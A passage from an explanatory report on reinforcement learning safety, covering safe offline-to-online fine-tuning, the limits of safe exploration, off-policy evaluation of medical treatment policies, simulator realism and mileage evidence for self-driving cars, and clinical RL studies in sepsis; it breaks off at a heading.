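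*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) tested policies that continue to imitate recorded behaviour while they learn online. They collapsed even after a warm-up of 25,000 steps, five times that of Warm-start RL, and with imitation weights from a tenth to ten times the usual value. Only removing the imitation term prevented collapse. The policy could then improve by building on a frozen generative model of the recorded behaviour, even when the recordings were of low quality. Experiments with a simpler type of policy suggested that this frozen model must be flexible enough to represent varied behaviour.

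These experiments measure reward or task success, so fine-tuning under safety constraints needs separate evidence.

### What happens to safety costs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that pre-training offline is "not a loophole around safety": once the policy collects new data, it must meet the safety requirements of any online controller. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, measured what happens when a policy trained offline under a safety constraint simply continues training online. The constraint was safety on average, with a limit of 20 on the expected cost per episode. They compared this naive approach with their own method, Marvel, in simulated tasks:

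| Task | Cost of offline policy | Naive, one-fifth through | Naive, at the end | Marvel, one-fifth through | Marvel, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17.0 | 180.5 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| CarCircle | 14.0 | 71.1 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| BallRun | 3.0 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| BallCircle | 11.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| CarRun | 72.0 | 64.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

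Naive fine-tuning can make a policy unsafe or too cautious to be useful. In HalfCheetah, it raised the reward from 113 to 1,696 by the first measurement, while the cost rose to nine times the limit. In BallCircle, the cost fell to zero, but the reward dropped from 166 to 55.

One cause is that the offline value function can estimate future cost poorly. Most recorded steps have no cost, so it predicts almost none for familiar actions, while pessimistic training makes it predict high costs for unfamiliar ones. In BallCircle, the rank correlation between estimated and actual costs was only 0.17 for recorded situations. For randomly chosen situations it was −0.25, meaning that actions with higher actual costs tended to have lower estimates.

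The other cause is the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which sets how many points of reward the policy will give up to avoid one unit of cost. Training maximises

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit. In BallCircle, one offline method ended with a λ of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. Starting at 1,500 would discourage almost all exploration. Starting at 0 lets the policy ignore cost until violations have pushed λ up.

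Marvel addresses both causes. Before fine-tuning, it re-estimates the offline policy's reward and cost values from the recorded data, without the pessimistic penalties. In BallCircle, this raised the rank correlation for costs to 0.83 in recorded situations and 0.36 in random ones. During fine-tuning, a feedback controller adjusts λ based on the current violation, the accumulated violations and the recent rise in cost. Chen and colleagues gave the naive version the same feedback controller, so the differences in the table mostly reflect the corrected value estimates.

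Marvel can exceed the cost limit while it is learning. Its re-estimated values tend to be too optimistic for unfamiliar actions, which Chen and colleagues welcome because it encourages exploration. Costs could spike early in fine-tuning before the controller brought them down, because the multiplier responds to violations only after they occur. With a different offline method for CarRun, Marvel's cost was 60 after 300 episodes, three times the limit and well above the offline policy's 17, before it ended at 19.2.

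### Keeping the old policy available

In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) identify two sources of danger in naive fine-tuning: conflicts between the safety constraints and the requirement to stay close to the data, and errors in the learned model that predicts what each action will do. FOSP keeps the offline policy frozen and trains a second policy beside it. In each state, both policies propose an action, and FOSP scores each proposal by its estimated reward minus its estimated safety cost, after scaling both. It then chooses between them at random, favoring the higher score. The old policy can therefore take over when the new one proposes something worse, as long as the estimates reflect the difference.

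Fine-tuning with FOSP reduced the average safety cost per episode in all five simulated navigation tasks, for example from 18.1 to 0.1 in one and from 9.5 to 2.1 in another. The final cost averaged across the five tasks was 0.54 for FOSP and 171 for DreamerV3, a similar method without safety constraints.

The results were less reassuring on a real robot arm, which had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles that were absent from its training data. In three tasks with 20 tests each, collisions fell from 50–60 percent of tests before fine-tuning to 20–30 percent afterwards, but the arm still hit an obstacle in 40–45 percent of tests while it was learning. Success rates rose from 20–40 percent to 50–65 percent. Even for the best final result, four collisions in 20 tests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the collision rate is about 6 to 44 percent.

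The mix of safe and unsafe recordings also mattered. In simulation, training mostly on safe data produced a policy that earned high rewards but often violated the constraints, because the model had too few unsafe examples to learn to predict danger. Training mostly on unsafe data made the policy too cautious to explore.

Other designs let the learner explore behind a separate safety filter, as in Cai, Zhang and Wang's *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, or switch to a recovery policy when the estimated risk is too high, as in *Failure-Aware RL* (2026).

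### Two worlds that look the same

A better algorithm might avoid more of these violations, but without some prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid them all and still find the best policy. For example, a drug dose that no patient of a certain kind has ever received might cure such patients or kill them. Every existing record and the effects of every lower dose would look the same either way.

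Let p be the probability that the learner ever tries the dose. Before the first attempt, it observes the same things in both worlds, so p is the same in both. The learner kills a patient in world B with probability p and misses the cure in world A with probability 1 − p, so the two failure probabilities always add up to 1. A learner with p = 0.01 would be fairly safe in B but miss the cure 99 percent of the time in A. A larger network or more records of the same kind can change p, but only by the same amount in both worlds.

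*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Much of RL theory avoids it by assuming that every error is recoverable, either because the learner can get back to any state or because someone resets it. Another approach judges the learner only from its current position, so a learner that has fallen into a trap counts as successful if it does as well as possible there.

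Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a stronger result for learning agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything. If no course of action gives nearly maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible.

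A sufficiently pessimistic learner can avoid destruction by giving up the possible benefit. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers a world model that matches all its experience but predicts zero reward forever after some event that has not yet happened. It therefore avoids the event or, if every action looks equally bad, lets a human mentor choose. In the drug example, it would set p close to zero and not discover the cure.

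Small tests can often reveal a hazard before it causes harm. A driver can brake lightly on a suspicious surface before relying on the brakes, and a doctor can start with a small dose. But a small test is informative only if the response to a small action predicts the response to a larger one. That assumption is a form of prior knowledge, and it would be wrong for a drug that suddenly becomes toxic above a certain dose.

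### What the learner must know in advance

Engineers can give the learner prior knowledge as a *known safe region*, a set of states and actions they have already shown to be safe. The learner starts there and expands the region by applying what it learns to similar situations. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) describes two tightropes on which the same action changes the agent's position in the same way, so what the agent learns on one rope applies to the other. A car developer might similarly measure braking on an icy test track with plenty of room to slide, but the result helps on a public road only if the ice there behaves similarly.

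A *model class* is the set of worlds considered possible. If engineers know that braking is never weaker than on the icy road described earlier, where the car needed 56 metres to stop, a learner that at first brakes from 60 metres away is safe in every world in the class. It can brake later once it has measured better grip.

A *safe fallback* is a policy that can keep the system safe starting from any state the learner may enter. It has to work from the moment the learner hands over control, so hard braking doesn't qualify if a car on ice is already too close to the van ahead. Theoretical guarantees often require more than a fallback. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) cites two algorithms that satisfy initially unknown constraints. Both assume periodic resets, observable safety costs and a policy known to meet the constraints with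 a margin.

A human mentor can replace some of this knowledge. But Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, both the rate of questions and the extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero over time.

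That result also assumes that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. Using advice for situation x′ in situation x must reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. If a car's sensors give identical readings on dry road and on ice, the distance is zero, and the assumption wrongly implies that the same braking advice is equally safe on both.

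Some methods need less prior knowledge because they learn from failures. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) requires only a signal that a catastrophic failure has occurred, and its experiments compare methods by how many such failures they cause. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that a learner can identify unsafe actions in a finite expected number of steps. Detecting them faster requires more exposure to unsafe events, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital.

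### A budget for exploration

A more modest goal is to limit how much worse the learner may perform than an existing policy. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) studies problems where each decision affects only its own reward. Its algorithm builds up a budget by taking cautious actions that earn more than a baseline set from the recorded data. It tries a promising but uncertain action only when that would not use up much of the budget. In a sequence of medical treatments, however, one bad decision can do harm that later decisions cannot repair.

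*Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets a limit on how far performance may fall below a baseline policy in each episode, which in its medical experiment means for each patient. The algorithm estimates a conservative baseline from all the data so far. A second policy explores treatments that might prove better, and the algorithm overrides it when necessary to stay within the limit. With high probability, the limit holds for every patient. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the algorithm learned while keeping performance close to or above the baseline for every patient.

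The guarantee assumes that a single exploratory step uses at most half the budget. With a budget of 10 points, an algorithm that stops exploring once it has used 5 cannot exceed 10. But this assumption rules out the fatal dose in world B, so someone must already know that no permitted dose is that harmful.

"No worse than the baseline" is also a weaker promise than "safe" because the baseline may be dangerous. Suppose survival scores 100 points, death scores 0, and 10 percent of patients die under the baseline. A budget of 2 points lets exploration raise each patient's risk of death by two percentage points, so the expected number of deaths among 1,000 patients could rise from 100 to 120 without breaking the promise.

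A broader reward could also hide harm by letting shorter hospital stays offset more episodes of dangerously low blood pressure. If the baseline works less well for a new group of patients, the standard the learner must meet falls too, whereas a fixed limit on such episodes would not change.

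## Can a controller be shown to be safe before it is deployed?

Developers who want approval for a new controller can estimate its performance from old records, run it in a simulator, or operate it in the real world under supervision. All three methods can reveal that a controller is dangerous, but showing that it is safe is much harder. Old records contain few runs that resemble what the new controller would do, a simulator may be wrong in situations nobody has checked, and supervised operation seldom lasts long enough for rare accidents to occur.

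### Reweighting old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under a different one. *Importance sampling* does this by giving more weight to the recorded runs that the new policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a run is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Both probabilities contain the same factors for how runs start and how the world responds, so these cancel and only the policies remain:

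w = [πₑ(a₀|s₀) / π_b(a₀|s₀)] × [πₑ(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × …

Here πₑ is the policy under evaluation and π_b is the behaviour policy. The estimate is the average of w × R over all records, where R is the total reward of a run. Suppose clinicians give a drug to one patient in five, chosen at random, and the new policy would give it to everyone. Among 100 records, 20 patients received the drug and 14 of them survived. Each treated patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the others have a weight of 0, so the estimated survival rate is 5 × 14/100 = 70 percent, calculated without a model of how patients respond.

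The method quickly becomes less reliable as the number of decisions grows. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) analysed sepsis records with up to 20 treatment decisions per patient. If a fixed rule agrees with clinicians 70 percent of the time at each of 20 steps, only about 8 in 10,000 records (0.7²⁰) will match it throughout. Each matching record has a weight of 1/0.7²⁰, about 1,253, and the other 9,992 have a weight of zero. One more death among the eight lowers the estimated survival rate by 12.5 percentage points. If 11 records happen to match instead and all 11 patients survive, the estimate is 138 percent.

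*Weighted importance sampling* prevents such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In the example, the estimate becomes the share of survivors among the matching patients. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this form has lower variance but introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow. The estimate still relies on only eight patients, and even if all eight survive, the data are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a death rate as high as 31 percent.

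The *effective sample size* expresses how much information the weights leave:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If eight weights are equal and the rest are zero, the effective sample size is 8. If one of the eight is ten times as large as each of the others, it drops to 17²/107, or about 2.7. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500 patients for its proposed policy. The effective sample size can also be small when sequences are short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) studied stroke treatment with only two decisions per patient, and the effective sample size was 0.21 percent of 44,894 patients, or about 94. The most common treatment in that study was 35 times as frequent as the rarest.

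Gottesman and colleagues counted the patients with non-zero weights in the estimate for a learned sepsis policy. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had one, and their stays were less than a third as long as the average. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients. More records match when a policy stays close to existing practice. If a policy had a 95 percent chance of agreeing with the clinician at each step, about 3,600 of 10,000 records would match at all 20 steps. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to evaluate policies that resemble what physicians already do, which leaves larger changes to treatment untested.

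### Filling the gaps with a model

A *model-based* estimate uses every record. Analysts fit a model of how patients respond to treatment, then simulate the new policy with it. The estimate varies little from sample to sample, but it inherits the model's errors, which Jiang and Li point out are generally hard to measure from the data.

The sepsis study shows how large such errors can be. It scored survival as +100 and death as −100, multiplied by 0.95 for each four-hour interval. Under the clinicians' policy, 21 percent of patients died, and the policy's value was about 30. If every patient had survived, it would have been about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall from 13 intervals to fewer than six.

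*Fitted Q evaluation* estimates a value function without a separate patient model. It applies the Bellman update to the records, but uses the action that the policy being evaluated would take next instead of the error-prone maximum over all actions. Rhee found that policy training produced values 5 to 131 times as high as these estimates across about 450 runs. Fitted Q evaluation must still extrapolate when the policy being evaluated chooses treatments that are not in the records.

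A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with importance weights. For a single decision, it averages the following over all records:

V̂(s) + w × (r − Q̂(s, a))

Here Q̂(s, a) is the predicted reward for the recorded action, V̂(s) is the predicted reward under the new policy, and r is the reward that followed. Suppose the model predicts 80 percent survival with the drug from the earlier example. By chance, 24 of the 100 patients received it, rather than the expected 20, and 17 of them survived. Plain importance sampling gives 5 × 17/100 = 85 percent, although only 71 percent of treated patients survived. The model predicted 19.2 survivors among the 24, which is 2.2 too many, so the doubly robust estimator subtracts 5 × 2.2/100, or 11 percentage points, from the predicted 80 percent and gives 69 percent.

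If analysts must estimate the clinicians' treatment probabilities, the doubly robust estimate still approaches the correct value with enough data if either those probabilities or the model is right. But the estimator still multiplies weights across a sequence of decisions, and both the probabilities and the model can be wrong. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a weighted version. When Gottesman and colleagues used it, the learned sepsis policy appeared to beat the clinicians, but the lead disappeared under a weighted estimator that used no model. Some of the apparent lead probably came from the model overestimating the policy's benefit.

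The choice of reward can also change which policies appear to perform well. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, evaluated 138,240 policies for setting ventilators, using records from 1,118 intensive-care admissions, and found that 17,182 of the policies performed well. When the researchers changed how the evaluation reward balanced short-term measurements and final outcomes, 44 percent of those 17,182 policies no longer performed well.

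### A lower limit on performance

For a safety case, the best estimate matters less than how bad the true value could be. One standard limit, Hoeffding's inequality, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true value ≥ average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of runs and b is the largest possible weighted return. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows why this fails with importance weights. In a simulated driving task with 20 steps and returns between 0 and 1, the average over 100,000 runs was 0.191. The largest weighted return observed was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion, so the 95 percent lower limit was about −5.8 million, even though the true value cannot be negative.

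Their own method caps every weighted return at a threshold, which they choose using a twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower limit on the average capped return also holds for the original average. With a threshold near 100, the limit rose to 0.154. If the records lack an action that the new policy would take, the missing returns count as zero, which makes the limit too low rather than too high. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, build this kind of check into training, so that their algorithm returns a policy below a chosen performance level with probability at most δ.

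Such a limit can cover safety directly if a run scores 1 when it contains no safety violation and 0 otherwise. The limit then holds only if the runs are independent, the world stays the same and the probability of each recorded action is correct. Software that chooses advertisements, one of the uses Thomas and colleagues tested, can log these probabilities. Clinicians do not record them, so analysts have to estimate them from the records.

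### Causes that nobody recorded

All these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. An unrecorded influence of this kind is called a *hidden confounder*. For example, a doctor might choose a treatment because a patient looks frail, but not write down the reason.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which treatment has no effect. In a medical version, half the patients are robust and survive, half are frail and die, and only the doctors can tell them apart. At each decision, doctors give a drug to 55 percent of the robust patients and 45 percent of the frail ones. Among patients who receive the drug at every one of 20 decisions, the robust outnumber the frail by (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1. The estimated survival rate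 is therefore 98 percent for always treating and 2 percent for never treating, although the true rate is 50 percent for both.

More records of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but no less wrong, so a high-confidence limit would lie close to the wrong value. Neither the weights nor a model of outcomes can correct the error, even when combined.

Real records can mislead in the same way. In one test by Gottesman and colleagues, never giving sepsis patients fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) appeared to be the best policy, because the only records that matched it came from patients who had needed neither treatment and were at lower risk from the start. In an informal check, patients died least often when the clinicians' doses had matched the learned policy's. This seemed to support the policy, but the same pattern appeared for a policy that chose doses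 at random.

No statistical test can prove that the records include every confounder. *Sensitivity analysis* instead assumes a limit on the influence of unrecorded confounders and calculates the range of values the policy could have under that limit. Namkoong and colleagues express the limit as Γ, the largest factor by which an unrecorded confounder can change the odds of one treatment over another. In the example with the ineffective drug, Γ is only about 1.5.

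In their simulated sepsis problem, a hidden cause affected only the initial decision about antibiotics, and the evidence in favour of antibiotics held up to Γ = 5.6. When every decision may be confounded, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the ranges stop being informative near Γ = 1.5. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives sharp bounds, the narrowest range that the assumed limit permits, but someone still has to choose that limit. If the range is too wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation until new data resolve the confounding.

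Confounding can also enter through the reward, where a common form of sensitivity analysis does not detect it. In Rhee's stroke data, a learned policy appeared to improve on physicians' decisions (p = 0.0002). By the usual measure, only an extremely strong hidden confounder could have explained this result. But the reward depended on patients' disability after three months, which largely reflects how ill they were on admission. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' initial condition, the improvement fell by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). The correction could also remove some real benefit, but Rhee estimates that it would remove no more than about 27 percent.

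Researchers sometimes claim clinical benefit from patient records alone. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) concludes that its learned policy can reduce mortality by a large margin. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the methods used to estimate a policy's effect from records share assumptions, so agreement between them would not settle such a claim. Zhao recommends following retrospective work with *silent trials*, in which the system makes recommendations for current patients but clinicians do not act on them, and then with limited use and controlled trials. A silent trial can expose faulty inputs and strange recommendations, but it cannot show what would happen to patients if clinicians followed the advice.

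### How a policy exploits a simulator

In a simulator the new policy can act freely, so evaluators don't have to search old records for matching runs. But training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

Suppose a simulated car can brake at 7 m/s² but the real one can brake at only 5 m/s². From 15 metres per second, the simulated car stops in 16.1 metres, so a policy with a reward for progress might learn to start braking 17 metres from a stopped van. The real car needs 22.5 metres and hits the van at about 27 km/h. A policy that brakes at 40 metres would be safe both in the simulator and on the road. The simulator's braking error does no harm until a policy depends on it, and further tests in the same simulator would not reveal it. Similarly, a car trained among simulated drivers who always make room could learn to cut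 in too closely.

Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose the simulator puts at most a share ε of the probability on the wrong next states at each step. A simulated run and a real one then diverge with probability at most ε per step, so over T steps their collision probabilities differ by at most Tε. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.0001, the difference could be as large as ten percentage points. Confirming a collision risk of about one in a million per run this way would require an ε of about one in a billion or less. This is a worst case, since many errors have nothing to do with collisions, but it means that a simulator can look realistic and still be too inaccurate to prove that collisions are very rare.

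Engineers can measure a simulator's realism by running the same controller through the same scenario on a road and in the simulator, then comparing the two drives. Waabi, a developer of self-driving vehicles, claims a "realism score" of 99.7 percent from its own version of this test, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. Waymo claims, based on internal benchmarks, that its simulator is the most realistic to date. The two companies' claims do not share a common scale.

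Even a sound paired test applies only to scenarios that someone has driven in the real world. Waymo says it can simulate tornadoes and wandering elephants, but to check a simulated elephant this way, it would need a real drive past one. A simulator could also get a high average score despite errors in the seconds before a crash, because those seconds are a tiny part of driving. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that companies are not doing enough real-world testing to establish whether their simulators are good enough. She particularly objects to using simulated data both to build and to validate the simulators.

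Simulators are more convincing as a way to find faults. Engineers can investigate a specific simulated collision on a test track, and they can make rare hazards common in the simulator. If a pedestrian steps out once every 10,000 miles in reality but once every mile in the simulator, each resulting collision counts as 1/10,000 of a collision when estimating the real collision rate, as in importance sampling. The calculation requires an accurate estimate of how often the hazard really occurs, and it omits hazards nobody thought to simulate.

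### How many miles without a death?

Test operation avoids the problem of realism, but rare events take a long time to measure. If each trial has an independent probability p of an accident, the probability of none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*.

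For road deaths, miles take the place of trials. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. A fleet would have to drive 3/1.02 × 100 million, or about 294 million miles, without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher. The full-year rate of 1.10 in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives about 273 million miles. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need between five and six years to drive either distance.

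That requirement assumes nobody dies. After one death, the fleet would need about 465 million miles in total to support the same conclusion at the 2026 rate. Showing a modest improvement takes far more miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 20 percent below the national rate, it would need around 14 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing any improvement at 95 percent confidence.

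In a statement to Axios, Waymo cited 127 million miles without a human driver. A fleet as dangerous as average US driving would have about a 27 percent chance of covering that distance without a death. Crashes that cause serious injuries are more frequent than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner, and Waymo uses them in its own comparison with human drivers. Extending such a result to deaths requires assuming that deaths fall in proportion to injuries.

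The benchmark also varies by state. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so the required distance is 638 million miles in Rhode Island and 189 million in New Mexico. A fair comparison would also match road types, speeds and weather.

Before deployment, test cars usually have a safety driver, whose interventions prevent some of the accidents that engineers are trying to count. A clean record is therefore evidence about the car and driver together. Engineers have to simulate the moments after each intervention to find out what the controller would have done alone.

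### After an update or in a new city

The rule of three assumes that the risk stays the same throughout the test. A software update changes the policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again. If a developer drives each version 10 million miles before replacing it and no one dies, the upper limit for any one version is still 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 29 times the national rate.

A new city changes the situations the car meets and sometimes how its surroundings respond to it. Suppose 5 percent of miles there are on snow, which the fleet has never driven on, and the car is 20 times as dangerous on snow as elsewhere. The overall risk is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 times the old one, no matter how many miles the company has already driven without snow. Similarly, Zhao warns that a treatment policy validated in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or record-keeping.

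Developers can argue that much of the old evidence still applies. They can replay recorded drives through the new software to find where its decisions differ, and compare the new city's roads, weather and traffic with those of the cities they already serve. They can then test the differences and expand the service gradually. Waymo, for example, says simulating rare situations helps it extend its service to more cities safely. Replay is exact only until the new software first acts differently from the old, because other road users would then have reacted differently too.

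Suppose a new version behaves identically to the old one in replay on 99 percent of miles. To keep deaths due to the changed 1 percent below 1.02 per 100 million miles of all driving, the developer must show a rate below 1.02 deaths per million changed miles, which takes about 2.9 million changed miles without a death. The fleet would have to drive 294 million miles in ordinary service to accumulate them, so knowing where the change lies saves no time on the road. The developer can save time by concentrating tests on the changed situations, but track tests can cover only the situations that can be staged safely, and simulator results again depend on how realistic the simulator is.

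## What has reinforcement learning done in clinical care so far?

Researchers have used RL to derive many treatment policies from hospital records but have tried very few on patients. Much of the work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. No published trial appears to have tested whether an RL policy for sepsis saves lives. Researchers have got further with insulin dosing, running small trials in which doctors reviewed the recommended doses.

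### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but they are often unsure how much to give. Too little can leave the organs short of blood, and too much fluid can build up in the lungs. The AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, suggests doses of both. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers trained the system on data from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays in Boston from 2001 to 2012. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient in each block to one of 750 states. The policy selects a dose of each treatment for each state.

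In the announcement by Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre behind the project, senior author Aldo Faisal said the system had "the life time experience of 8 doctors" and had learned the best decisions for each situation, but patient records alone cannot establish that those decisions were the best.

In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues objected that the method's four-hour blocks may miss rapid changes in a patient's condition, according to *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025). That same year, the method's developers published further details in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) and maintained that RL could produce useful recommendations from intensive-care data.

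Three of the five researchers behind the AI Clinician also helped write the study by Gottesman and colleagues that exposed weaknesses in how sepsis policies are evaluated. One experiment tested how much a policy depends on the way patients are sorted into states. The researchers sorted patients into 100 states, learned a policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the sorting algorithm. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14 percent. Two policies that picked at random among the 25 treatments would agree 4 percent of the time. The experiment used the same kind of records as the AI Clinician and a similar method, but it did not test the AI Clinician itself.

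### Why the sickest patients can get the least treatment

Gottesman's team also found that a standard RL algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure on a scale from 0 to 24. Suppose survival scores +100, death scores −100, and half of the sickest patients die despite aggressive treatment, so the estimated value of that treatment is 0. The records contain no such patients who went untreated, so the algorithm has to extrapolate the value of doing nothing. If that estimate is above 0, the policy withholds treatment from the sickest patients.

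Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, identified a second cause, which can operate even when the records include every treatment. If one state mixes severe and milder cases, the policy cannot tell them apart. In this invented example, a high dose makes no difference to milder cases and raises survival in severe cases from 40 to 60 percent:

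| | Survivors with low dose | Survivors with high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Milder cases | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Severe cases | 4 of 10 | 54 of 90 |
| Whole state | 85 of 100 | 63 of 100 |

Across the whole state, the low dose appears to be 22 percentage points better, because doctors mostly gave it to patients who were likely to survive anyway. The policy therefore chooses the low dose for everyone.

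To reduce this bias, Liu and colleagues gave more weight to the measurements that best tracked treatment and outcome before sorting patients into states. The resulting policy gave more treatment to sicker patients, as doctors do. But its value estimates still implied, with 99 percent confidence, that 69.9 percent of the doctors' decisions were suboptimal. The estimates also showed no significant difference between the doctors' policy and one that never gave vasopressors and always gave the least fluid. This implausible result suggests that some of the bias remained. The researchers acknowledge that some states still mixed different kinds of patients.

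A policy can also overtreat if it has too few options. When Gottesman and colleagues gave an RL policy intubation as its only treatment option, it chose to intubate noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care but had no other way to treat them. The excess disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were also available.

### An unreported bedside study

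The AI Clinician's developers moved gradually towards tests at the bedside. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the system. In the XP1 study, off-duty doctors reviewed the AI Clinician's output on data from UK patients, so it could not affect anyone's treatment.

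The next study, XP2, was designed to run the system in real time beside about 64 patients in four intensive-care units. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial and lists it as "not yet enrolling". Another copy of the registry entry, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, lists its status as "unknown", with a last update in February 2023 and completion planned for June 2023. The team does not appear to have published any results.

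Individual recommendations would be hard to judge even in a completed bedside study. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which tested clinicians in simulated cases, notes that sepsis treatment arguably has no correct answer to compare recommendations with. A doctor who sees an unusual recommended dose must decide whether it is an improvement or a mistake, possibly without an explanation from the system.

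### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, first receive the vasopressor norepinephrine. Doctors can add a second drug, vasopressin, but have little trial evidence on when to do so. A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used RL to derive a rule for this single decision.

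They trained the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, it could start vasopressin or not. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker that rises in shock. They then compared the rule with doctors' decisions in 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals:

| | Doctors | RL rule |
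|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at that time | 9 | 7 |

The rule's average reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 52. In 628 California patients held back from training, the difference was 15 points, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

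A second analysis compared hours in which a patient's treatment matched the rule with hours in which it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching the rule was associated with 19 percent lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4 mmol/L, were associated with higher odds of death.

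### What the comparison can show

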